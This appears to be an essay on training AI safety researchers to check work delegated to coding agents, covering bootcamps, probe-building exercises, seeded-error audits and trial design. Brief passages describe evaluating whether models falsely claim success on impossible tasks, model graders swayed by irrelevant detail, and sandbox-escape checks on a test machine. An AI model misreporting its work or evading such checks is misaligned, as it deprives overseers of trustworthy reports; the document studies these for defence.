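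Small projects fill the two to four weeks after the first month. Each lasts one to five days and ends with at least an hour spent on what went wrong. Longer projects follow, in sprints of one or two weeks. Models can write much of the code by then, but Nanda recommends reimplementing a key experiment by hand before publishing if models wrote most of it.

He bases the order on how quickly people find out whether they were right. Someone fixing a broken experiment knows within minutes or hours. Someone learning to choose good research questions may wait months, so he advises beginners to take their first questions from existing papers and work on the skills with faster feedback. A person who debugs twenty experiments in a fortnight has tested twenty guesses about how models behave, far more practice than they would get from a month of reading.

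Agents have since become good at many of the skills that are quick to learn. A newcomer in late 2026 can skip debugging and go straight to the slower skills, such as spotting that a result doesn't support the claim, which Nanda counts among the slowest to learn. It isn't obvious that this works. Debugging may have been how people learned to be suspicious of results, in which case skipping it saves a few weeks but makes the next stage harder. Or it may have been a slow way to learn something that people can learn in an afternoon from McDougall's failed experiments.

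Nanda expected his advice on AI tools to date quickly, and parts of it have. He preferred an editor in which people read the model's code as they go, and thought Claude Code, Anthropic's more independent coding agent, was bad for learning. McDougall gave more permissive advice only five months later. Reimplementing key experiments by hand also takes relatively more time now, since an agent may finish in an hour what takes a person three days. Still, a researcher has few key experiments, and three days is not long if a company will use the result to decide on a release.

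### Thirty hours without writing code

BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety. Its post *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* is about a much shorter project, a 30-hour research sprint. "Vibe-coding" means letting a model write the code without going through it line by line. The post acknowledges that beginners often feel guilty about this, as if they were cheating. It argues that writing and understanding every line is sometimes appropriate, but not in a sprint this short.

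BlueDot's main reason is that nobody can learn both engineering and research in a 30-hour sprint. A sprint should train research taste, which here means choosing experiments, forming hypotheses worth testing and changing one's mind when the results are surprising. People develop it by going through this cycle many times. If each experiment takes two hours of thinking and four hours of coding, a trainee can do five in a sprint. If an agent cuts the coding to half an hour, they can do twelve.

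They will also have more time to write up the project, which brings feedback and perhaps the next opportunity. They will probably work with coding agents for the rest of their careers, so they may as well start practising. These are strong reasons for someone deciding whether research suits them, because a person who spends 25 of the 30 hours fixing software learns hardly anything about whether they like research.

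The argument assumes that the results are real. If two of the twelve experiments have a flaw like the unequal prompt lengths, those two may well produce the biggest surprises of the week, because the sound experiments will mostly give unremarkable results. A trainee who changes their intuitions to fit the flawed results has learned something false, and the speed of the sprint leaves them little time to find out. Nanda warns beginners that the more exciting a result is, the more likely it is to be wrong.

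BlueDot agrees that trainees need to be sure the code does what they intended. It suggests asking the same model to summarise the code, then asking questions until they are confident. This should catch many cases where the code doesn't do what the trainee asked for. The method has some support from Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which the two highest-scoring AI users had the assistant write their code and then questioned it, although two people are very little evidence.

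Questioning the model is much less likely to catch a bad request. If the trainee's own instructions led to the unequal prompt lengths, the model can truthfully confirm that the code follows them. The trainee's confidence is also a poor signal to stop checking, because people who know little about a subject run out of questions quickly. Reading twenty of the prompts would take perhaps ten minutes of the 30 hours and wouldn't depend on the model's account of its own work.

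### What the advice has in common

Much of the apparent disagreement is about different stages of training:

| Source | Stage | What people do themselves | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Five-week bootcamp | Exercises such as building a transformer | Since 2026, possibly the exercises that seem less worthwhile |
| Nanda | First month | Code the core techniques | Explain, set exercises, criticise |
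| Nanda | Research projects | Question the results, implement key experiments again | Much of the code |
| BlueDot Impact | 30-hour sprint | Choose experiments, interpret results, write up | All the code |

Someone could follow all of this advice in order, doing ARENA's exercises first and vibe-coding a sprint two months later. By then they would know what a typical probe score looks like and have some idea of what could be wrong with an unusual one. But BlueDot's post is partly for people who are new to AI safety, and some of them will do the sprint first. They will have the same 30 hours and the same agent, but much less of the knowledge they need to check the agent's work.

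Doing the sprint first may work. Heid's calculus students also left hand practice until last and did well, though their course was planned around that order. Following the sprint with ARENA, rather than another sprint, would resemble that order reasonably well.

The programmes disagree about how much checking is enough. Before publishing, Nanda wants a person to rebuild the most important experiments, whereas BlueDot is satisfied with a good conversation with the model. The difference probably reflects the stakes, because few people will rely on a beginner's 30-hour project. But beginners may carry habits from the sprint into later work that more people rely on.

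### What ARENA's participants said they had learned

ARENA held its eighth bootcamp from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous one. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished, twelve of whom had a doctorate or were working on one. They rated their skills out of ten before and after, and estimated how long the material would have taken them to learn alone. ARENA had asked the 29 participants in its seventh bootcamp, in January and February, to rate themselves too:

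| Subject | January–February cohort, before and after | May–June cohort, before and after | Time to learn alone (May–June estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

In May and June, participants ended the course more confident in evaluations than in either of the other subjects, but only one of the 26 chose the evaluations week as their favourite part. Participants often found its exercises less polished than the earlier ones and said they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

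Better exercises could fix some of this, but evaluations are also harder to give feedback on. An automatic test can check whether a function in a transformer returns the right numbers and show the learner the result at once. Judging whether a set of questions measures deception or something else takes a person who knows the subject, and a teaching assistant with a dozen pairs of learners to help can't read every dataset.

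The estimate of 1.3 weeks also fits this explanation. The week teaches people to call models from a program, generate questions with a model and use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. A competent programmer could learn most of that alone, and an agent can already do much of it. Participants seem to have had little trouble with the work they could delegate, and to have wanted more help with the rest.

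### Why a self-rating can't show understanding

The rise from 3.7 to 7.3 is encouraging, and there is no reason to doubt that people learned a lot in five weeks of full-time work with good teachers, but it can't show whether they understand the work they delegate.

Participants mostly rated their confidence in doing things, such as designing an evaluation, which rose from 5.0 to 8.1, and building an agent, which rose from 4.5 to 8.3. Someone can be good at designing evaluations without ever having tried to find the fault in somebody else's. The ratings also don't show whether participants imagined working alone or with a model. In late 2026, someone who could build an agent in an hour with Claude but not at all without it might reasonably give themselves an 8.

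People's standards also change as they learn. A beginner who thinks an evaluation is just a scored list of questions may rate themselves 5. After a week of learning about baselines and contaminated data, the same person may know much more and still say 5, because they have realised how much there is to know. ARENA tried to allow for this by asking participants afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been, although this is also a self-rating. In the May–June cohort, most thought their first ratings had been about right, a significant minority thought they had been too low, and two participants thought they had been too high.

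The two cohorts show how much self-ratings can vary for reasons other than skill. The May–June participants came through a more competitive selection and had more academic experience, but they rated themselves lower at the start in reinforcement learning and evaluations. ARENA suggests that many were doctoral researchers from other fields who were especially aware of what they didn't know, and doesn't think they were weaker. This is plausible, so a difference of nearly a point can reflect modesty as much as skill. The gains within each cohort are three or four times as large, so growing confidence is unlikely to explain all of them, but it could explain some.

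Confidence is most useful when people have had many chances to discover that they were wrong. Participants had fewer such chances than before in the evaluations week, and they finished it with the highest self-ratings. Those ratings may have been accurate. To find out, ARENA would have to give participants a flawed evaluation and see whether they noticed, which is the kind of measure a training programme needs.

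### Rules on AI use

ARENA's report on the May–June bootcamp gives no rule about using AI tools in the exercises, so McDougall's advice is the nearest thing to a public policy. Agentic coding was among the topics participants most often asked ARENA to add. ARENA still asks applicants to its next bootcamp to code well in Python, and still plans to have participants program in pairs. Teaching agentic coding as well would make sense, particularly if the lesson includes an agent's mistakes. A participant who has just built a probe by hand is well placed to look for faults in one that an agent built.

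MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a particular test or form allows it, and warns that MATS monitors for this and may disqualify people. The page gives no rule for the 12-week fellowship itself. Fellows work on their own research with a mentor, so the mentor presumably decides, and two fellows in the same cohort could get opposite instructions. MATS tells people who want a structured curriculum with clear assignments to reconsider applying. It therefore has no set exercises to which a rule like ARENA's old one could apply.

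One of the tests for the autumn 2026 cohort did allow AI. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), by an applicant who won a place with OpenAI's safety team, describes a coding test that took about an hour and a half. The test was mostly about writing good evaluations of language models' output, and it came with an AI assistant that the applicant found "frustratingly stupid". A weak assistant may make the test better, since applicants can't hand everything over to it, but the test probably also measures patience.

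A second test presented a fictional situation involving AI. Applicants had to suggest hypotheses and decide which to follow up first, apparently without becoming overconfident or giving weight to irrelevant details. In the final 25-minute interview, applicants presented a paper they had received the day before, then answered questions about it and about their own research ideas. This resembles the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which people have to explain research without AI, and it is a quick way to check whether applicants understand what they have submitted.

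In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), Nanda asked applicants to his group to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. About 32 of them would then do five weeks of paid online work, ending in a two-week sprint in pairs, and about eight would go on to the full fellowship. An agent could now produce a respectable write-up in much less than 12 hours, so he probably learns more about a person from the five weeks than from the first task.

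MATS's older coding test may not have measured what its mentors cared about. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis published outside MATS's own website, examines three cohorts that took the same commercial coding test. Applicants who got in scored higher than those who didn't (AUC between 0.70 and 0.78), but among those who got in, scores were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02). The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

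Coding skill may still matter. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, and if MATS took weaker coders only when they were impressive in some other way, coding could help everyone's research and still show no correlation within that group. Each of the three figures also comes from only 57 to 71 fellows. Still, they suggest that above a certain level, a better score on a programming test is a poor reason to prefer one applicant to another. MATS now lists both research taste and technical implementation among the things it tests.

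### The skills employers can't find

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill they described and the hardest to find. MATS defines it as the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects well and set priorities without constant guidance. This supports BlueDot's choice of what to train. But employers still wanted people with the kind of deeper technical training that bootcamps provide, and people who can navigate a large codebase.

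Employers had noticed that experienced engineers recognise when a model's code is badly designed and tell it what to change, while junior engineers often accept the code as it is and someone later has to rewrite it. MATS concludes that automation may raise the standard people have to meet. Employers expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years, and more people who can judge research and direct AI systems.

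As MATS says, this is a summary of impressions, and it doesn't include the number of interviewees who held each view. It also doesn't show how the experienced engineers developed their judgement. They wrote a lot of code by hand, but they also spent years dealing with the consequences of bad design. If they learned from dealing with those consequences, making juniors write more code by hand would help less than making them maintain what their agents wrote six months earlier.

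BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers struggled most to find people who can own and lead work without much supervision. For engineers, this included having enough technical depth to make good design decisions about complex systems. An agent can help with these decisions, but the person responsible for the system still has to notice when the agent's advice is bad.

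Employers ask for independence partly because they have too few people to supervise new researchers. MATS found that a shortage of senior researchers limits hiring even at organisations with money to spend. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in the field in 2026. Many of them will therefore have nobody to check their agents' work closely, and will have to find the mistakes themselves.

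Employers also find it hard to tell which fellows can work independently. Some interviewees told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Agents will probably make this harder, because a fellow with a good agent can produce competent work on a mentor's idea without understanding it well. Employers asked for standard evaluations from mentors, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence, among other things. It would be useful to add whether a fellow can find errors in an agent's work, but a mentor who meets them for an hour a week may never see them try.

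## Designing and testing a training programme

Nobody has tested a programme that teaches safety researchers to understand the work they delegate. The design proposed here is an inference from studies of other groups, mostly school pupils, programmers, doctors and pilots, and a trial could prove it wrong. In this design, trainees do a few steps by hand, delegate the rest to an agent and then look for mistakes in the agent's output.

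### When to do a step by hand

A trainee should do a step by hand at least once if the step is new to them, its errors are hard to see in the output, and later judgements depend on it.

Of these conditions, newness has the best support. Children who knew few multiplication facts lost most by reading answers from a calculator, and programmers who were new to Trio learned less about it with an assistant, however long they had been programming. The evidence for the condition about later judgements comes mainly from the Danish pupils whose weak algebra kept them from following a calculus lesson. The condition about hidden errors is only a prediction, based on how easily others can check each task.

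Doing a step by hand is probably not worth the time if the trainee already knows the step and needs only occasional practice. The same is true if the step's errors are obvious, because the trainee will notice them and can learn about the step then, or if nothing depends on the step, because a mistake would do little harm.

A beginner usually can't tell which errors are hard to see, so a mentor or course designer should apply the rule. They should apply it to each step separately, because even a short request like "train a probe" includes some steps that meet all three conditions and others that meet none.

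### Four tasks

| Task | New to most trainees? | Errors hard to see? | Later judgements depend on it? | What to do by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting code | No | Seldom | Somewhat | Compare a few plotted points with the data |
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Choose and split the examples, train one probe |
| Grading rubric for an evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Write the rubric and grade about 30 answers |
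| Statistical comparison | Partly | Yes | Yes | Decide what counts as one observation |

Plotting is the easiest task to delegate. A plot can hide a mistake, such as code that silently drops missing values, but a trainee can check a few points in minutes without having written the code.

Evaluators often have a model grade thousands of answers using a rubric, which is a set of scoring instructions. A rubric that rewards admitting uncertainty might give top marks to a model that hedges about everything, and the average score would look normal. Model graders are also biased. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of experiment designs, each made up of a design from a published paper and the same design with a flaw added. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder design in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs. The older Opus 4.6 did so for only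 43%, although it was right about 66% of the time if each order counts separately. Models tended to favour a flawed design if it looked more specific or more conventional. A trainee who grades 30 answers before seeing the model's grades can find out whether the model is rewarding something other than what the rubric was meant to reward.

Most trainees know some statistics, and software does the arithmetic reliably. The hard part is deciding what to count. Suppose an agent compares how often a model lies under two different instructions. It uses 20 questions for each instruction, collects 50 answers to each question, and treats the resulting 1,000 answers as independent. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only

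1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 64

independent answers. The true margin of error is then about four times what the agent reports. A trainee should make this decision by hand and leave the calculation to the agent.

### Building a probe and breaking it

To start the probe exercise, the trainee writes 100 factual questions and gets one honest and one deceptive answer to each from a small open model, using prompts of equal length. They set aside 20 questions and their answers for testing, then train a linear probe on the activations from the other 80 without help from an agent. Before testing the probe, they write down the accuracy they expect.

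They then compare the probe with methods that can't detect deception, such as a classifier that uses only which words occur. *PRISM* (2026) describes an audit of a published probe meant to detect whether a model knows it is being tested. The probe had scored 95.1%, but a word-counting classifier scored 96.5% on the same sentences, largely by using words such as "test" and "hypothetical".

Researchers can also compare a trained probe with probes that have random weights, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Random probes can score surprisingly well on small datasets. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a trained probe reached an AUC of 0.98 at its best layer, but 95% of random directions at that layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91. A trained probe with an AUC of 0.85 there would have been within the range of random ones.

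Next, the trainee breaks the experiment by leaking test data into the training data. The crudest way is to copy the test answers into the training set, which should raise the score. A subtler way is to shuffle all 200 answers and split them individually instead of by question. For each test answer, there is then about an 80% chance that the other answer to the same question is in the training data.

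This kind of overlap between training and test data can lower a probe's score, though most trainees will probably expect it to raise the score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a probe for which 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data. It scored 21.75%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The probe had learned to recognise each pair, so it gave a test reply its partner's label, which was always the opposite of the correct one. Another probe in the same project scored 84.5% when its training data included exact mirror images of the test examples.

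Leaky data splits distort some results much more than others. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a leaky split more than doubled one reported difference, from 0.037 to 0.085. But *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared ordinary splits with careful ones for five models, and the AUROC never changed by more than 0.003.

The score alone can't show whether there is a leak. The reliable check is to count the units that appear on both sides of the train-test split, which should be zero. An agent can do the counting, but someone has to decide what counts as a unit, such as a question, a pair of answers or a person. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses a dataset with several questions about each scientist, so splitting it by question still puts the same scientist on both sides. A trainee who has caused such a leak on purpose will probably think to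 ask what the unit is.

A leak doesn't necessarily explain a high score. The *PRISM* audit found that 676 of the published probe's 1,370 test examples had a partner in the training data, and that some examples appeared in both sets word for word. After the auditors removed both problems, the word-counting classifier still scored 96.0%, so word counts were enough to explain the high score. Trainees should therefore repair each fault they find and measure again.

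### Auditing twenty probes from an agent

The trainee now asks an agent to train twenty more probes, on other models or other kinds of deception. The request should specify the unit for splitting the data and the baselines to run. It should also ask for the code, the logs, the split datasets and every run the agent tried. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model audit the work of automated research systems for faults such as selective reporting. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A person who reads only an agent's summary probably has similar difficulty detecting such faults.

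Before the trainee sees the results, a trainer puts a flaw into ten of the twenty probes, without revealing how many. The trainee accepts or rejects each probe. For each rejection, they name the fault, find its cause and predict how repairing it will change the score. Then they repair the fault and check whether they were right.

Some checks work on all twenty probes at once. If the trainee shuffles the labels before splitting the data, there is nothing left to learn, so accuracy should fall to about 50%. A higher figure suggests that copies of the test examples are in the training data. This check won't reveal unequal prompt lengths, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with length. The trainee can also add an obvious signal to the data and confirm that the probe detects it. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) used controls of this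 kind on agent-written analysis scripts before running them on any results. These and other fixed checks caught two errors, including a statistic that wrongly counted decisions made after a game player had run out of ammunition.

The exercise might take a week, with two days to build the probe, one to break it and write the request, and two for the audit, or about 45 minutes for each of the twenty probes. Afterwards the trainee can delegate probes routinely, with an occasional unaided audit to keep the skill.

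### An exercise for evaluators

A trainee evaluator can follow the same steps with a test of whether a model admits failure. They write five impossible coding tasks, write a rubric for the model's final report, and grade 30 reports by hand. Then they try to break the test, for example by adding precise but irrelevant details to reports that falsely claim success and checking whether a model grader starts to accept them. Grading reports one at a time may be particularly unreliable. Every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested was less accurate when it scored designs separately than when it compared two side by side.

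Next, an agent writes twenty variants of the test and the trainee audits them. The flaws the trainer plants might include a supposedly impossible task that can be done, or a rubric that counts a vague apology as an admission of failure. The trainee should also log in to the test machine and try to reach an outside address.

### Studying the flaws first

Heid's calculus students learned the concepts first and practised the procedures last, and trainees could do the same. They would spend the first two days on probes that an agent had built, while a teacher explained what was wrong with the faulty ones. They would then do the audit of twenty probes, and build and break their own probe at the end of the week. They would reach realistic work sooner, and would know why splitting a dataset matters by the time they did it themselves.

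Beginners can repair faulty AI work quite early. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course who asked an assistant for code. If the code was correct, the system secretly had the same model write up to five buggy versions, and showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. When the first code a student received contained an added bug and the student chose to edit it, they fixed it without asking the assistant again 92% of the time. The median edit changed only four characters.

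But these students could see that the code had failed a test, and their teachers had warned them to expect mistakes. They therefore had much less need to notice that there was an error, and practised finding its cause instead. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how much they learned from the practice.

Building the probe first, as Buchberger would advise, seems safer for people who will have little supervision, because Heid's order depended on a carefully planned course. Studying the flaws first could work just as well with a good full-time teacher.

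### Scoring an audit

Suppose a trainee flags 6 of the 10 faulty analyses and 3 of the 10 sound ones. The hit rate is 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3. Psychologists combine the two into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"), which is unrelated to the effect size d:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−0.52) ≈ 0.78

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means the trainee flags sound work as often as faulty work. If someone flags all ten or none, z is infinite, so scorers usually add a half to the number flagged and one to the total.

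The false alarms matter because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. A second trainee who flags 9 of the faulty analyses and 7 of the sound ones catches 50% more errors than the first, but their d′ is almost the same, at 0.76. The second trainee is more suspicious but no better at telling good work from bad. Which trainee a research group would prefer depends on whether a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary recheck.

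Twenty analyses are too few to judge an individual. The 95% interval around the first trainee's 0.78 runs from about −0.4 to 1.9, so they could be guessing or very good. A programme can use a group's average, but it shouldn't pass or fail anyone on a test this short.

### Choosing the errors

Researchers in medical imaging have done similar tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

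| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time. Experts did better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of cases as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

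A test for safety researchers should also begin with some sound analyses, because people check less carefully once they trust a tool. Ten flaws in twenty analyses suits practice, but that rate is far higher than most researchers will meet at work and may make trainees unusually alert. About 12 in 40, as in the mammogram study, seems a reasonable compromise for the final test.

The flaws should include some that trainees don't expect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Trainees who have spent a week on leaked data may look only for leaks and miss other flaws.

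The training should also cover missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all deletions. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), all three AI auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data both to choose a model and to test it. Human checkers might therefore help by catching omissions, although neither study tested whether people catch more of them than AI does.

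Trainers will want to use flaws that models miss, since models can catch the others, but the missed ones are also the most likely not to be real flaws. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review their pairs. The reviewers confirmed the flaw in 38 of the 41 pairs that three strong models had all judged correctly, but in only 52 of the 79 that all three had got wrong. At least two people who know the subject should agree on each flaw before trainers treat it as real.

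The sound analyses need just as much checking. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers rejected 27 software patches that the study had classed as correct. In 24 cases the reviewer had named a real defect, usually one that the official fix shared. Only one rejection named a defect that definitely didn't exist. A trainer who counted all 27 as false alarms would mark down good checkers. Trainees should also give reasons as well as verdicts, because one model in the study accepted 28 faulty patches even though it had described the defect in 16 of them.

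Flaws should also range from obvious to subtle, or everyone will get much the same score. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Everyone should have the same time limit, because without one an audit test may measure patience more than understanding. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers drafts with one wrong figure and limited how many figures they could look up. The reviewers caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

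### A randomised trial

A trial could randomly assign trainees to three groups. One group would build and break a probe by hand at the start of the week, and another at the end. In the third, an agent would build and break the probe while trainees questioned the agent about its work, a habit associated with high quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial. All three groups would have the same teachers, number of hours and audit of twenty probes.

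Everyone would take a seeded-error test at the end of the week and another, with new analyses, three months later. The markers shouldn't know who was in which group. The main outcome, chosen in advance, would be the difference in average d′ at three months between those who built a probe first and those who never built one. Comparing those who built one first with those who built one last would show whether the order matters.

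Each test should include a part where trainees can use an agent, and the researchers should also give that part to the agent alone. If the agent does as well alone as it does with the trainees, the trainees have added nothing, and the programme should teach something else.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

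people. Shen and Tamkin found d = 0.74, which would require 29 people per group, or 87 in all. The effect here would probably be smaller, because even the third group spends the week studying probes. Early estimates also tend to shrink. Shen and Tamkin allowed for this after their pilots by planning for an effect of 0.85, and still got slightly less. For d = 0.4, a trial needs 98 people per group, or 294 in all.

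A single bootcamp is much too small for this trial. If the 26 people who finished ARENA's last course were split into two groups, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 1.1 or larger. Even a two-group trial designed to detect d = 0.4 would need more than seven courses of that size. However, at least 2,000 people are expected to complete safety fellowships in 2026, so the 294 participants needed would be at most 15% of that year's fellows. The programmes would have to agree on a common exercise and test.

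Cheating would increase the number of people the trial needs. If a quarter of the people who were supposed to work by hand secretly used an agent and learned no more than the third group, an effect of 0.4 would shrink to 0.3, and the trial would need 174 people per group. Screen recordings, which Shen and Tamkin used, cost less than recruiting the extra trainees.

A short test also increases the number of trainees the trial needs, because chance adds to the spread of scores. Suppose trainees' true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a test with ten faulty and ten sound analyses, a true effect of 0.74 would appear as 0.48, and the trial would need about 67 people per group instead of 29. Doubling the test to forty analyses would reduce the group size to about 48. At ten minutes each, forty analyses take nearly seven hours, so the items have to be much smaller than the probes in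 the exercise.

The analyses used in a test also have to be independent of one another. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, people worked out answers to quiz questions by scrolling to code in other questions. Analyses written by a single agent may also share code, and a trainee who spots a flaw in one would then recognise it in the rest.

The trial could also show that hand work isn't worth the time. If it found no difference between groups of 98 people, the 95% interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.28, which would rule out an effect of 0.4. Programmes could then use those three days for something else.

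### If AI soon replaces researchers

This training may be too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the November forecast of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about AI. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term roughly means that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

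Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. The main disagreement is about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed amount of computing power, which Erdil doubts. Full automation covers far more than research, so safety researchers could lose their jobs well before 2040 even if Erdil is right.

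The best length of training depends on how many months of useful work remain afterwards. In the table, a month of work by a fully trained researcher is worth 1, and the values for shorter training are invented. The last three columns multiply the value of a month by the number of months left after training.

| Length of training | Value of each month's work | Replaced after 6 months | Replaced after 12 months | Replaced after 160 months |
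|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.50 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 80 |
| 1 month | 0.70 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 111 |
| 3 months | 0.85 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 133 |
| 6 months | 0.95 | 0 | 5.7 | 146 |

If AI replaces researchers by the middle of 2027, a month of training is best. If it happens at the end of 2027, one month and three months are equally good. If it happens around 2040, six months is best, though a longer course might be better. Someone who isn't sure which forecast to believe could reasonably choose three months, which is as good as one month if replacement comes at the end of 2027 and not much worse than six months if it comes around 2040.

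This calculation treats every month of work as equally important, but research done just before AI takes over could matter much more, because it may affect whether companies hand over to a system they can't trust. With even odds on 12 and 160 months, three months of training is better than six if work in the 12-month case is worth at least seven times as much per month. That figure is not absurd if the short forecast is taken seriously.

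The calculation also assumes that trained people become useless once AI can replace them. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align AI that capable, so somebody will have to judge whether the evidence justifies relying on it. Three months of training won't enable anyone to check superhuman research line by line, but it might help them notice when all the evidence comes from one kind of test or from the system under study. But a few senior people may make those decisions, in which case training hundreds of newcomers would help only indirectly.

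Programmes can avoid relying on a forecast by teaching in short blocks. The week on probes would come first and be useful by itself. Trainees would then start a real project and return for another block every month or two, for as long as people still do this work.

Short timelines also weaken the case for waiting for the trial. With 294 people and a three-month follow-up, it is unlikely to produce results before late 2027, which may be too late to change anyone's training. The exercise takes a week and needs an agent, a small open model and a trainer who can plant ten good errors. A bootcamp could run it with its next cohort and keep the audit scores for other programmes to combine with their own later.
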